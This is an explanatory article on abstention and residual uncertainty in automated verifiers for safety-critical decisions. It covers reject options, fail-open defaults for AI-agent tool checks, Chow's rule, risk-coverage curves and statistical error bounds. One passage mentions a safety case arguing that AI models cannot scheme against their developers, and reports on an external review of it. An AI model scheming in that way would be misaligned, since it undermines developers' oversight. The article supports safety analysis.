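# Abstention and Residual Uncertainty in the Automated Verification of Safety-Critical Decisions

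## What does it mean for a verifier to abstain?

An automated verifier is a program, model or procedure that checks a proposed decision before it takes effect. The proposal may be a diagnosis, a manoeuvre planned by a self-driving car, a software release, or a payment that an AI agent (a language model with access to software tools) is about to make. A mistake in any of these can injure people or cause irreversible losses. The simplest verifiers accept or reject. Others can also abstain, which means that they give no verdict. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the subject, dates work on abstaining classifiers back to at least 1970. The field's usual term, "reject option", is slightly misleading because rejecting an input there means abstaining on it, whereas a verifier that rejects a decision has judged it unsafe.

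*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a working example, a verifier for financial claims that checks the figures AI agents draw from company filings. It runs several checks on each claim, such as whether the reporting period, the source of each number and the formula are correct. It accepts the claim if every applicable check passes and rejects it if any check proves a violation. If no check proves a violation but a required one cannot finish, perhaps because the cited passage is missing, the verifier abstains, since missing evidence for a number does not show that the number is wrong. An abstention therefore leaves open whether the claim is right and is not a weak form of rejection.

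A verifier can prevent harm only if it runs early enough. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for AI agents, distinguishes a denial that stops an action from one that lets the action run and withholds its result. If the action deletes a database, withholding the result does not prevent the deletion.

### Refusing, deferring and the default

An abstention is a refusal if the action does not go ahead and nobody else takes over the decision. It is a deferral if the case passes to another decision-maker, usually a person or a slower and stronger check. The verifier's output may be identical in both cases. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a model to answer YES, NO or TBD. The system around the model determines whether a TBD leads to human review, a search for more evidence or a conservative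 fallback.

That system also needs a default rule for what happens to the action when the verifier gives no verdict, and the safety of the abstention depends on that rule.

When a verifier abstains, the system may block the action. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes a simulated distillation column in which an AI supervisor proposes new target settings. Before a proposal takes effect, a safety gate copies the plant's state, simulates it 30 minutes ahead under the new settings and checks the result against nine constraints on variables such as purity and liquid levels. If the simulation fails, the gate cannot reach a verdict and blocks the proposal. Blocking suits this plant because it has a safe state, a fallback condition in which the hazard is absent or small. When a proposal breaks a constraint, the gate substitutes the last target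 it accepted. A car in the middle of overtaking has no such convenient fallback, so blocking its next manoeuvre may be more dangerous than allowing it.

The decision may instead go to someone else. For example, a manager tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without specifying which Sarah, how much or why. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design in which a check outside the model holds back the payroll command and the agent asks the manager for exactly the missing items. If questions and one limited check do not settle a case, it goes to a human operator with an account of what the agent attempted and what it could not establish. The task stays open throughout, and only the next step is paused.

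When a verifier abstains, the action it was checking may still proceed. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) documents a product that checks the tool calls of AI agents against a company's policies. A setting called the fail mode determines what happens when the checker does not answer. Under "closed", the agent's software refuses the call. Under "open_with_alert", it records the gap in a local journal and lets the call run. The vendor recommends "closed" for every role whose policy is meant to be binding, but the default is "open_with_alert". Unless the customer changes it, the checker's failure to answer has the same effect as an acceptance.

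Engineers call these policies fail-closed and fail-open. Fail-open can be the safer choice, since delaying a resuscitation drug to check the dose can do more harm than giving the dose unchecked. But operators should be able to see afterwards which actions went unchecked. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* puts these actions in a separate category in the records, because counting them as compliant inflates every estimate of reliability and counting them as violations deflates it.

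### Counting verdicts and errors

A verifier can wrongly accept an unsafe decision (a false acceptance) or wrongly reject a safe one (a false rejection). Guan and colleagues ran their verifier on 357 answers that AI agents had given to financial questions, of which 190 were wrong. For comparison, they instructed a language model to accept or reject each of the same answers. The counts below treat a wrong answer as an unsafe decision.

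| Outcome | FinVerify | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 69 | 155 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 21 | 120 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 135 | 69 |
| Correct answers rejected (false rejections) | 65 | 12 |
| Abstentions | 67 | 1 |

Coverage is the share of cases on which the verifier gives a verdict. FinVerify gave a verdict on 290 of 357 cases (81.2%), and the judge did so on 356 (99.7%). Selective risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. FinVerify made 86 errors (21 + 65), a selective risk of 29.7%, and the judge made 132, a selective risk of 37.1%.

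On that measure the two look fairly close. They are not close in the error that usually matters most for safety: FinVerify accepted 11% of the wrong answers and the judge 63%. FinVerify paid for this by rejecting 39% of the correct answers, against the judge's 7%. Selective risk adds the two errors together as if they cost the same, so anyone who uses it in a safety-critical setting should report them separately as well. (The comparison does not rank the two methods fairly. FinVerify could read filing tables that the judge could not, and its designers had derived its categories of check from the same 190 wrong answers.)

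The counts also show how much the outcome depends on what happens by default when the verifier abstains. By subtraction, FinVerify's 67 abstentions consisted of 34 wrong answers and 33 correct ones. If the system had let all 67 proceed, the number of wrong answers getting through would have risen from 21 to 55. Blocking all 67 would have raised the number of correct answers withheld from 65 to 98, out of 167. Coverage and selective risk are the same in both scenarios. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the general point that these two measures cover only the verdicts a verifier gives itself. If a person or another model then decides the cases it left open, operators have to assess all the final decisions, whoever made them. Chow's rule, the classic formula for when to abstain, covers the special case in which every abstention carries the same fixed penalty.

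### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for the best possible model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is as unsure of the word as of the toss, but before the coin lands they can resolve only their uncertainty about the word, by looking it up in a dictionary.

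Let *x* be everything the verifier receives about a case, and let *p* be the true proportion of safe decisions among all cases with that *x*. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about *p*, and more data or a better model reduces it. Uncertainty about individual cases can remain even when *p* is known. Suppose *p* is known to be exactly 0.7. If the verifier accepts all such cases, it will be wrong in 30% of them, and if it rejects them all, it will be wrong in 70%. Further training can't change these error rates, because the verifier receives the same *x* in every case.

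Hendrickx and colleagues describe two reasons for a classifier to abstain. In "novelty rejection", the input is too unlike the classifier's training examples. In "ambiguity rejection", the classifier cannot recover the relation between the inputs and the answer. Training on examples of the unfamiliar kind can resolve novelty, but it may not reduce ambiguity if the inputs lack the decisive feature. Ambiguity can also arise because the model is too simple for the task, such as a straight line used where the true boundary curves, and in that case a better model helps.

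According to *JUCAL* (2026), collecting more cases reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, while measuring more about each case reduces aleatoric uncertainty. The extra measurements may increase epistemic uncertainty, since the model then has more to learn.

For example, children's doses often depend on body weight, and *Description of a clinical decision support tool with integrated dose calculator* (Higi, Käser and colleagues, 2021) names dosing errors as a leading cause of preventable harm in young patients. Suppose an imaginary drug has a limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram and an order is for 200 milligrams. The order is correct for a 20-kilogram child but double the limit for a 10-kilogram child. A verifier that has the order but not the weight can learn from a million past orders how often such orders were correct, but not whether this one is. Once a nurse weighs the child,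 the verifier can check the order by multiplying the weight by the limit per kilogram. The uncertainty is therefore aleatoric for a verifier with fixed inputs but reducible for one that can ask for the weight. If the record has no dosing weight, the children's prescribing software described in *Using a computerized provider order entry system* prompts for one before the user can enter any medication.

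The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on the set-up rather than the case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the learner sees one feature and separate cleanly when it sees two. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, extend the point to AI agents, which can ask a follow-up question or look something up at any moment. They adopt the 2009 conclusion of the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen that the labels mostly record which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. Usage has drifted so far that *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) applies "aleatoric" to doubt about what the user wants and "epistemic" to missing facts about the world, even though an agent can reduce both, the first by asking and the second by checking.

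A verifier also can't compute the two quantities and choose a remedy from the result. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments across many estimation methods in which the two estimates, though meant to be separate, were almost perfectly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. It seems more useful to ask which piece of evidence would settle the case, and whether anyone can obtain it before the decision is due.

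A verifier can abstain only on gaps that its designers have given it some means of detecting, and sometimes it has no sign that evidence is missing. In tests by Guan and colleagues, an AI model was asked for Texas Instruments' total current assets in its 2025 fiscal year and answered 8,946 million dollars. Four items in the excerpt from the company's filing add up to that sum, and the answer passed the checks on source, period and arithmetic. FinVerify rejected it because it had the company's own filed formula, which includes a fifth item, inventory, worth 4,804 million dollars, bringing the total to 13,750 million. Without that formula, FinVerify would have accepted the wrong answer instead of abstaining.

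Some abstentions involve no uncertain fact. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian include what they call an authority gap, which neither data nor measurement helps resolve, because every detail of the action is clear but nobody entitled to approve it has done so.

### What remains after the checks

Residual uncertainty, residual risk and residual doubt have different meanings. Residual uncertainty is what is still unknown about a case or a system after the checks have run. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures have been taken, and it depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A residual doubt is a known gap in a safety argument that people have assessed and accepted instead of closing.

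The prescribing software shows how residual uncertainty, residual risk and residual doubt differ. It alerts the user when a new weight differs from the previous one by about 10%, so a nurse who types 18.5 kilograms for a child who weighs 17.5 will probably see no warning. The residual uncertainty is that the recorded weight may be slightly wrong. The same uncertainty creates a small residual risk for a drug with a wide margin between the useful and the harmful dose, and a much larger one for a drug with a narrow margin. Now suppose the hospital argues in writing that its dosing is safe, and the argument relies on the untested assumption that staff weigh children correctly on night shifts. That assumption is a gap in the argument, and it becomes a residual doubt when somebody has judged how much it matters and agreed to accept it.

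That last condition matters in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models were unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the company had listed objections to its own argument without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable. According to the paper, such a list does not justify accepting the risk.

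### Three families of verifier

What makes a verifier abstain depends on how it reaches a verdict. A statistical classifier learns from labelled examples, such as scans with known diagnoses. Hendrickx and colleagues write the abstaining version as a function *m* that returns either the prediction *h(x)* or an empty symbol, ∅. Usually the classifier abstains when its confidence score for a verdict falls below a threshold. Chandrasekaran instead trains the model on cases labelled as undecidable, so that it learns abstaining as one of its possible answers, and also lets the operator set a threshold.

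A language model used as a judge reads the proposed decision and the evidence, then writes its verdict as text. It needs no task-specific training, and whether it abstains depends heavily on what its instructions allow. The judge in the table above could answer only "accept" or "reject". The experimenters recorded an abstention when there was no claim to assess or when they could not parse its reply after a second attempt, so its coverage of 99.7% does not indicate how confident it was.

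Formal proof tools use fixed logical rules to check whether a property holds. The good ones are sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved, as long as their stated assumptions hold. The Linux kernel contains one that examines small programs, written for a system called eBPF, before the kernel runs them. It follows the paths a program could take. According to eBPF Docs, a loop of up to 100 rounds with 20 instructions and a few branches in its body counts as several thousand instructions toward a fixed complexity limit. If a harmless program exceeds the limit, the tool does not prove it safe, and the kernel does not load it. Other tools report "unknown" when they run out of time or have no method that can settle the question.

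Designers also combine the families. In FinVerify, a language model extracts the figures and fixed rules determine the verdict, in some cases with a proof tool called Z3. The rules discard any quotation that does not appear in the evidence, but they cannot ensure that the language model has assigned a genuine figure to the right year or unit. If it has not, the proof step starts from a false premise, even though its logic is valid. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often the model made this error.

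## How does abstaining trade coverage against risk?

A hypothetical verifier judges 10,000 proposed decisions and gets 500 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. Its operators then let it abstain on the 2,000 cases in which it is least confident. It still gives 8,000 verdicts, of which 80 are wrong, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1%. Abstaining avoids the other 420 errors but also withholds 1,580 correct verdicts, almost four for every error avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is compared with an abstention, and on who decides the 2,000 cases instead.

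### Chow's rule

The standard way to weigh this trade-off comes from machines that read the characters printed on cheques. Such a machine could reject a smudged character and leave it for a second scan or a human inspector. In papers from 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when it should do so. Both papers appear in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

Take a single case, and let *p* again be the proportion of safe decisions among all cases that look the same to the verifier. Its best verdict is to accept if *p* is above one half and to reject otherwise. The probability *q* that this verdict is wrong is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Let a correct verdict cost *w*c, an abstention *w*r and an error *w*e, in ascending order. The expected cost of giving the verdict is

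*q* · *w*e + (1 − *q*) · *w*c

and the cost of abstaining is *w*r, whatever the truth about the case. Abstaining is cheaper when the first quantity exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in *q* gives Chow's rule, which is to abstain when

*q* > *t*, where *t* = (*w*r − *w*c) / (*w*e − *w*c).

If a correct verdict costs nothing, an abstention costs 100 dollars of staff time and an error costs 1,000 dollars, then the threshold *t* is 0.1. The verifier should abstain whenever *q*, the chance that its best verdict is wrong, is more than 10%. With only two possible verdicts, *q* can never exceed one half, so if correct verdicts cost nothing and an abstention costs at least half as much as an error, the verifier should never abstain.

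Chow proved in 1957 that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of abstention. The 1970 paper added that selective risk cannot exceed *t*. Selective risk is the average *q* of the cases the verifier judges, and each of those has a *q* of at most *t*. At the margin, each additional abstention removes about *t* errors. When *t* is 0.1, abstaining on 100 more cases just below the threshold removes about ten errors and ninety correct verdicts. The earlier abstentions, on cases with a higher *q*, removed more errors per case on average.

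In one of Chow's examples, measurements from two classes overlap in a single range, where one class is twice as likely as the other. Three eighths of all cases fall in that range. A machine that always answers gets a third of those wrong, which is an eighth of all cases. To avoid these errors, it must abstain on the whole range, losing two correct answers for each error it avoids. No threshold makes it abstain on only part of the range, because every case there has the same *q*.

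The proof assumes that the verifier knows the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Chow also showed that if the probabilities are right, an operator can calculate the error rate from the abstention rates at different thresholds, without checking any verdicts. A mismatch between the calculated and observed error rates is a sign that the probabilities are wrong.

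### When the two errors cost different amounts

In Chow's 1957 paper, each kind of mistake can have its own loss, since misreading a 4 as an asterisk may do less damage than misreading it as a 9. For a verifier, the important difference is between false acceptance and false rejection. Let *p* be the probability that a decision is safe, *U* the loss from accepting an unsafe decision, *S* the loss from rejecting a safe one and *r* the loss from abstaining, with no loss for correct verdicts. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) · *U* for accepting, *p* · *S* for rejecting and *r* for abstaining. Accepting has a lower expected loss than abstaining when *p* > 1 − *r*/*U*, and rejecting does when *p* < *r*/*S*.

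Suppose *U* is 100, *S* is 5 and *r* is 1. The verifier should accept when *p* is above 0.99, reject when it is below 0.2 and abstain in between. If it is 95% sure that a decision is safe, it should abstain, but if it is only 85% sure that a decision is unsafe, it should reject. A single confidence threshold for both verdicts cannot produce this behaviour.

The range of *p* in which the verifier abstains shrinks as the penalty for abstaining, *r*, rises, and it disappears once *r* reaches *U* · *S* / (*U* + *S*), about 4.8 in this example. Beyond that point, the verifier should accept when *p* is above roughly 0.95 and reject otherwise.

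### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Chow's rule treats the cost of an abstention as fixed. That may be reasonable if the verifier refuses and a machine simply stops. If it defers to a reviewer, the cost includes the reviewer's own mistakes. Let a review cost *c*, let every error cost *L*, and let *e* be the probability that the reviewer gets this case wrong. Deferring then costs *c* + *e* · *L* on average, and the rule becomes: defer when

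*q* > *e* + *c*/*L*.

With a review at 100 dollars, an error at 1,000 and a reviewer who is wrong on 15% of similar cases, the verifier should defer only when its own chance of error exceeds 25%. A doubtful case is worth handing over only if the reviewer is sufficiently better at that case. (If false acceptances and false rejections cost different amounts, the reviewer's two error rates have to enter the sum separately.)

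In the 10,000-case example, the whole system's errors are the 80 the verifier still makes plus those the reviewer makes on the 2,000 deferred cases.

| Reviewer's error rate on the deferred cases | Reviewer's errors | Errors of the whole system | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 180 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 200 | 280 | 2.8% |
| 21% | 420 | 500 | 5.0% |
| 30% | 600 | 680 | 6.8% |

The verifier's selective risk is 1% in every row. The system makes fewer errors than the verifier did alone only if the reviewer is wrong on fewer than 21% of the deferred cases, which was the verifier's own error rate on them (420 of 2,000). A reviewer's record on ordinary cases is not enough to show whether they will meet this threshold, because the verifier defers cases that are hard for it, and these may be hard for the reviewer too.

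The reduction in errors may still not justify the cost of review. A reviewer with a 10% error rate reduces total errors from 500 to 280, so 2,000 reviews prevent 220 errors, or about one for every nine reviews. Review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about nine times as much as a review.

Deferring 2,000 cases may also be too many, even if the reviewer's error rate is below the 21% average. Suppose the verifier made 350 errors in the 1,000 least confident cases and 70 in the next 1,000, and the reviewer is wrong on 10% of either group. Deferring only the first 1,000 leaves 150 errors by the verifier and 100 by the reviewer, for a total of 250. Deferring the second 1,000 as well replaces 70 verifier errors with 100 reviewer errors, which raises the total to 280. Selective risk still improves from 1.7% to 1%, so an operator who looked only at selective risk would defer all 2,000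 cases and end up with more errors overall.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the effect of different thresholds. To plot it, the operator sorts the cases from highest to lowest confidence score and calculates the error rate among the verdicts given at each level of coverage. With the split just assumed, the example's selective risk is 1% at 80% coverage, 1.7% at 90% and 5% at 100%.

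Many operators cannot assign a loss to an abstention, so they cannot calculate Chow's threshold. They can instead set a limit on selective risk and find the highest coverage within it, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model. A limit of 1% would give 80% coverage here. This approach ignores what happens to the deferred cases. It also assumes the risk-coverage curve is known, but in practice operators estimate it from a limited number of past cases.

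The best possible curve comes from a score that ranks every correct verdict above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this curve as a benchmark, the perfect-ordering bound. Let *a* be the verifier's accuracy when it judges every case, and *c* its coverage (no longer the cost of a review). When *c* is at most *a*, every accepted verdict is correct, so selective accuracy is 1. When *c* is greater than *a*, the verifier accepts all its correct verdicts, which are a fraction *a* of all cases, and some wrong ones, so selective accuracy is *a*/*c*.

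In the example, *a* = 0.95, so a perfect score would let the verifier judge 9,500 cases without a mistake. At 98% coverage, its accuracy would be 0.95/0.98, or 96.9%. The actual score leaves 80 errors at 80% coverage, where a perfect score would leave none, so the gap at this coverage is one percentage point of accuracy. Part of that gap may be impossible to close, since no ranking can separate a safe decision from an unsafe one that looks identical to the verifier.

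The curve depends only on how the score ranks the cases. Operators may find that the verifier is right 90% of the time when its score is 0.99, and rescale the scores to match. This improves calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. But if the rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, the curve doesn't change. Chow's rule does need calibrated numbers, because it compares *q* with a threshold derived from costs. Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of recalibration on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a common method that can reorder cases slightly, made the scores much better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changes the ranking.

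### When selective risk can reach zero

A verifier that abstains on every case makes no errors. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked when a learner can guarantee zero selective risk, meaning no errors on the cases it judges, and still judge a useful share of all cases. They assumed a noise-free problem, in which one of the rules the learner considers is right in every case.

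One strategy is to keep every rule that fits the training examples and give a verdict only where all of those rules agree. Suppose a verifier is learning a maximum dose, and its candidate rules are "accept any dose up to *k* milligrams" for each whole number *k* from 1 to 100. Its training examples show that 40 milligrams is safe and 55 is not, so the rules with limits from 40 to 54 remain. These rules all accept doses up to 40 and reject doses from 55 upwards, but they disagree about the doses in between, so the verifier abstains there. The true rule is one of the remaining rules, so a unanimous verdict must be right.

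El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy with guaranteed zero risk can have higher coverage. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of abstentions has a guaranteed upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, there is in general no such guarantee. Even for rules that separate two classes with a straight line or a flat plane, some distributions of cases force a learner with guaranteed zero risk to abstain on everything. But if the cases come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, the same kind of rule can achieve zero risk with guaranteed positive coverage.

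All of this depends on the noise-free assumption, which is a strong one for medical or engineering decisions. If the safe dose depends on body weight and the verifier does not receive the weight, none of its candidate rules is right for every patient, and their agreement no longer proves the verdict correct. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) dropped the assumption in *Agnostic Selective Classification* and obtained a weaker result. Under certain conditions, a learner that may abstain can match the performance of the best rule in its class on the cases it judges, but it still makes errors on those cases if the best rule does.

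### What a low selective risk can conceal

As the FinVerify counts showed, selective risk weights false acceptances and false rejections equally. At the costs used above, 100 for a false acceptance and 5 for a false rejection, the 80 errors in the example total 1,350 if 10 of them are false acceptances and 7,050 if 70 are.

Severity also affects which cases the verifier should defer. A 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmless vitamin may matter less than a 2% chance of wrongly approving a lethal dose. A verifier that abstains on its least confident verdicts will defer the vitamin first and may not defer the other order. To avoid this, designers can rank cases by expected harm, the probability of an error multiplied by its severity. El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition of selective risk already permits this, because the loss it averages can vary by type of error. The perfect-ordering bound counts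 all errors equally, and Rabanser and Papernot leave its extension to errors of unequal severity for future work.

A model with low selective risk can also have too little coverage to be useful. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested a model that assigned each of 10,000 hospital encounters to one of 12 care pathways, as a possible aid to approving treatment in advance. The model acted on its answer only when its confidence reached a threshold.

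| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Accuracy on the cases it judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The high accuracy in the last row applies to only about 90 encounters, leaving staff to review the other 9,900 or so. With so few cases, one error more or less changes the accuracy by about a percentage point. The model's ranking was also far from perfect. Its overall accuracy was 34.8%, so a perfect ranking would have allowed it to judge 3,480 encounters without a mistake, but at only 23% coverage it was wrong on more than a third.

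### Summary measures

Researchers often reduce the whole risk-coverage curve to one number to compare methods. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. This area tends to be lower for verifiers that are more accurate overall, even if their confidence scores are poor. The excess area corrects for this by subtracting the area under the perfect-ordering curve, which leaves the average gap between the two curves. But a verifier that is right on only 35% of cases and ranks those cases above all the others has an excess area of zero, although it must abstain on the other 65% to avoid errors.

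Neither measure shows how a verifier performs at the coverage its operators will use. In the earlier example, 80 errors remain among the 8,000 verdicts given at 80% coverage. Suppose one verifier's 80 errors are spread evenly across its 1,000 most confident verdicts, and another's across the least confident 1,000 of the 8,000. If errors among the 2,000 deferred cases are also evenly spread for both, the area under the curve is about 3.1% for the first verifier and 0.7% for the second. Subtracting the perfect-ordering area lowers each by only about 0.1 points. Yet at 80% coverage both make 80 errors and defer the same number of mistakes. The difference in area matters only if the operators might move the threshold.

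Another recently proposed measure, according to Rabanser and Papernot, reweights the curve by coverage to reduce the influence of levels at which the verifier judges very few cases. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) reports, among other measures, the ratio between the error without abstention and the error at the lowest coverage tested. That ratio leaves out the coverage levels in between, including most of those at which anyone would want to run a forecasting system. For a safety decision, it is more informative to report the two error rates at the intended coverage and the number of cases handed over.

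### When more abstention makes things worse

If operators of the first of those two verifiers become more cautious and keep only the 1,000 most confident verdicts, selective risk rises from 1% to 8%. By Doku's theorem, selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones", bands of confidence in which the verifier is more accurate than it is above the band. This is because accuracy at the lower threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy above the higher threshold and the accuracy in the band between them, so removing the band lowers accuracy only if the band was the more accurate part.

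Doku describes the condition as straightforward, since it only requires that confidence mean what it should. It is harder to tell when real scores satisfy it. Doku studied systems that rank options, in which abstaining means falling back on a default such as a list of popular items. One experiment predicted film ratings and measured confidence by the number of past ratings. For users the model had never seen, confidence came from how often other people had rated the film. The typical prediction error (root-mean-square) fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points as the system abstained on more predictions, up to 25%.

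The result was different when the model learned from older ratings and predicted later ones, a case of distribution shift (a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it meets in use). The error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 as abstention rose to 10%, then climbed to 1.035 at 25%, which was worse than with no abstention. Long rating histories made the system confident about users whose tastes may since have changed. Resetting the thresholds on more recent data did not help, because the cases were still in the wrong order. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement among five models worked better, and the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 with one small rise along the way.

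The differences are small, and most of the evidence for the failure comes from this one set of film ratings, a limitation Doku acknowledges. Inversions can also occur without a change in conditions. In advertising data, a hand-tuned confidence score produced an inversion that disappeared when Doku trained a simple statistical model on the same features. Operators can look for inversions before deployment by grouping held-out cases into confidence bands and comparing each band's accuracy with that of the cases above it. The check needs enough cases in the highest bands, where a cautious operator will set the threshold and where errors are rare. Operators also have to repeat it when conditions change, since the film-rating score failed on later data.

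## Can a confidence threshold guarantee an error rate?

At 80% coverage, the verifier in the 10,000-case example gave 8,000 verdicts and got 80 of them wrong, a selective risk of 1%. Its operators know this only from a sample of labelled cases, and the same threshold may do worse on new ones. Operators who need selective risk to stay below 1% therefore need a threshold that keeps it below 1% on the sample by some margin, in case the sample happens to understate the risk. Under certain assumptions, they can calculate how large that margin has to be.

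### Calibrating on labelled cases

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to do this for an existing neural network. The operator supplies labelled cases that the network was not trained on, a target *r* for selective risk and a small probability δ. The method returns a threshold and a limit on selective risk at that threshold. The probability that the selective risk exceeds this limit is less than δ. This probability is over random draws of the labelled cases, so with δ = 0.05, fewer than one sample in twenty would give a limit that is too low.

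Take a single threshold first. The verifier gives *n* verdicts on the labelled cases, and *k* of them are wrong. If its true selective risk were *b*, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors would be

Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *b*^*j* · (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. The chance falls as *b* rises, and the upper limit is the value of *b* at which it equals δ. A verifier with a higher error rate than that would have produced so few errors with a probability below δ. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 80 errors in 8,000 verdicts and δ = 0.05, it is about 1.2%. For 8 errors in 800 it is about 1.8%, although the observed rate is 1% both times.

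An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to choose one that looks good only by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of tries by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, which takes about log₂ *m* steps for *m* labelled cases, or 14 for 10,000. They then divide δ by the number of steps, so that all the limits hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

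They tested the method on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 93.5% accuracy. With about 5,000 labelled images, δ = 0.001 and a target error rate of 1%, the network classified 78.6% of fresh images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On a harder set with 100 classes and a target of 2%, coverage was only 21%. The method limits errors but does not guarantee any particular coverage, and a poor confidence score leads to more abstention.

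### What an error-free sample can prove

The bound is simplest when the verifier makes no errors on the labelled cases. With *k* = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n*, so showing that selective risk is below *r* requires

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≤ δ, or *n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − *r*).

For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so at 95% confidence the operator needs about 3/*r* verdicts without an error. An error rate of one in a thousand requires 2,995 verdicts, and one in a million requires about 3 million, so testing alone can rarely confirm a very low error rate.

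These numbers are minimums. A single error raises the requirement for an error rate of one in a thousand from 2,995 verdicts to about 4,740. Trying 14 thresholds, as above, raises it to about 5,630 even with no errors. Abstentions don't count towards the total, so at 80% coverage the operator has to label 25% more cases than the required number of verdicts.

The operator needs even more labelled decisions to limit the share of unsafe decisions that the verifier accepts, because only unsafe decisions count as evidence about that share. If one decision in a hundred is unsafe, collecting 2,995 unsafe ones by random sampling requires labelling about 300,000 decisions.

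### Guarantees that hold on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method with a simpler correction and a weaker guarantee. The method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use labelled cases to set limits on a model's errors without assuming how the data are distributed. It works with any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter.

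For an abstaining verifier, a suitable loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct verdict or an abstention. If *k* of *n* labelled cases receive a wrong verdict, the method picks the most lenient threshold at which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next case as an error in advance. The proof needs the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new case is then no more likely to be an error than any of the others.

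In the 10,000-case example, the left-hand side is 81/10,001, or 0.81%. The bound limits wrong verdicts as a share of all cases, including those on which the verifier abstained, so selective risk can be much higher when coverage is low. If a verifier judges 5% of cases and wrong verdicts make up 0.8% of all cases, its selective risk is 16%.

The method does not apply directly to selective risk, which can rise when the threshold becomes stricter, as Doku's inversion zones showed. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses of this kind, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, but this reduces coverage if the loss often rises. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this case-by-case adjustment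 with smoothing out the rises in the average loss, which gives a lower curve but drops the correction for a finite sample. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof requires only stability, which means roughly that one extra case makes little difference to the result. A loss that never rises is one way to ensure this.

The conformal guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's because it holds only on average. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the average runs over both the labelled sample and the new case, so thresholds that are too strict can offset others that are too lenient. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation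 of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits were probably above 10%. A hospital that calibrates once gets only one of those thresholds, so Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is usually more relevant to a safety decision.

### A judge that can search the web

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to language models that judge whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact it could look up, so the system lets it search before abstaining.

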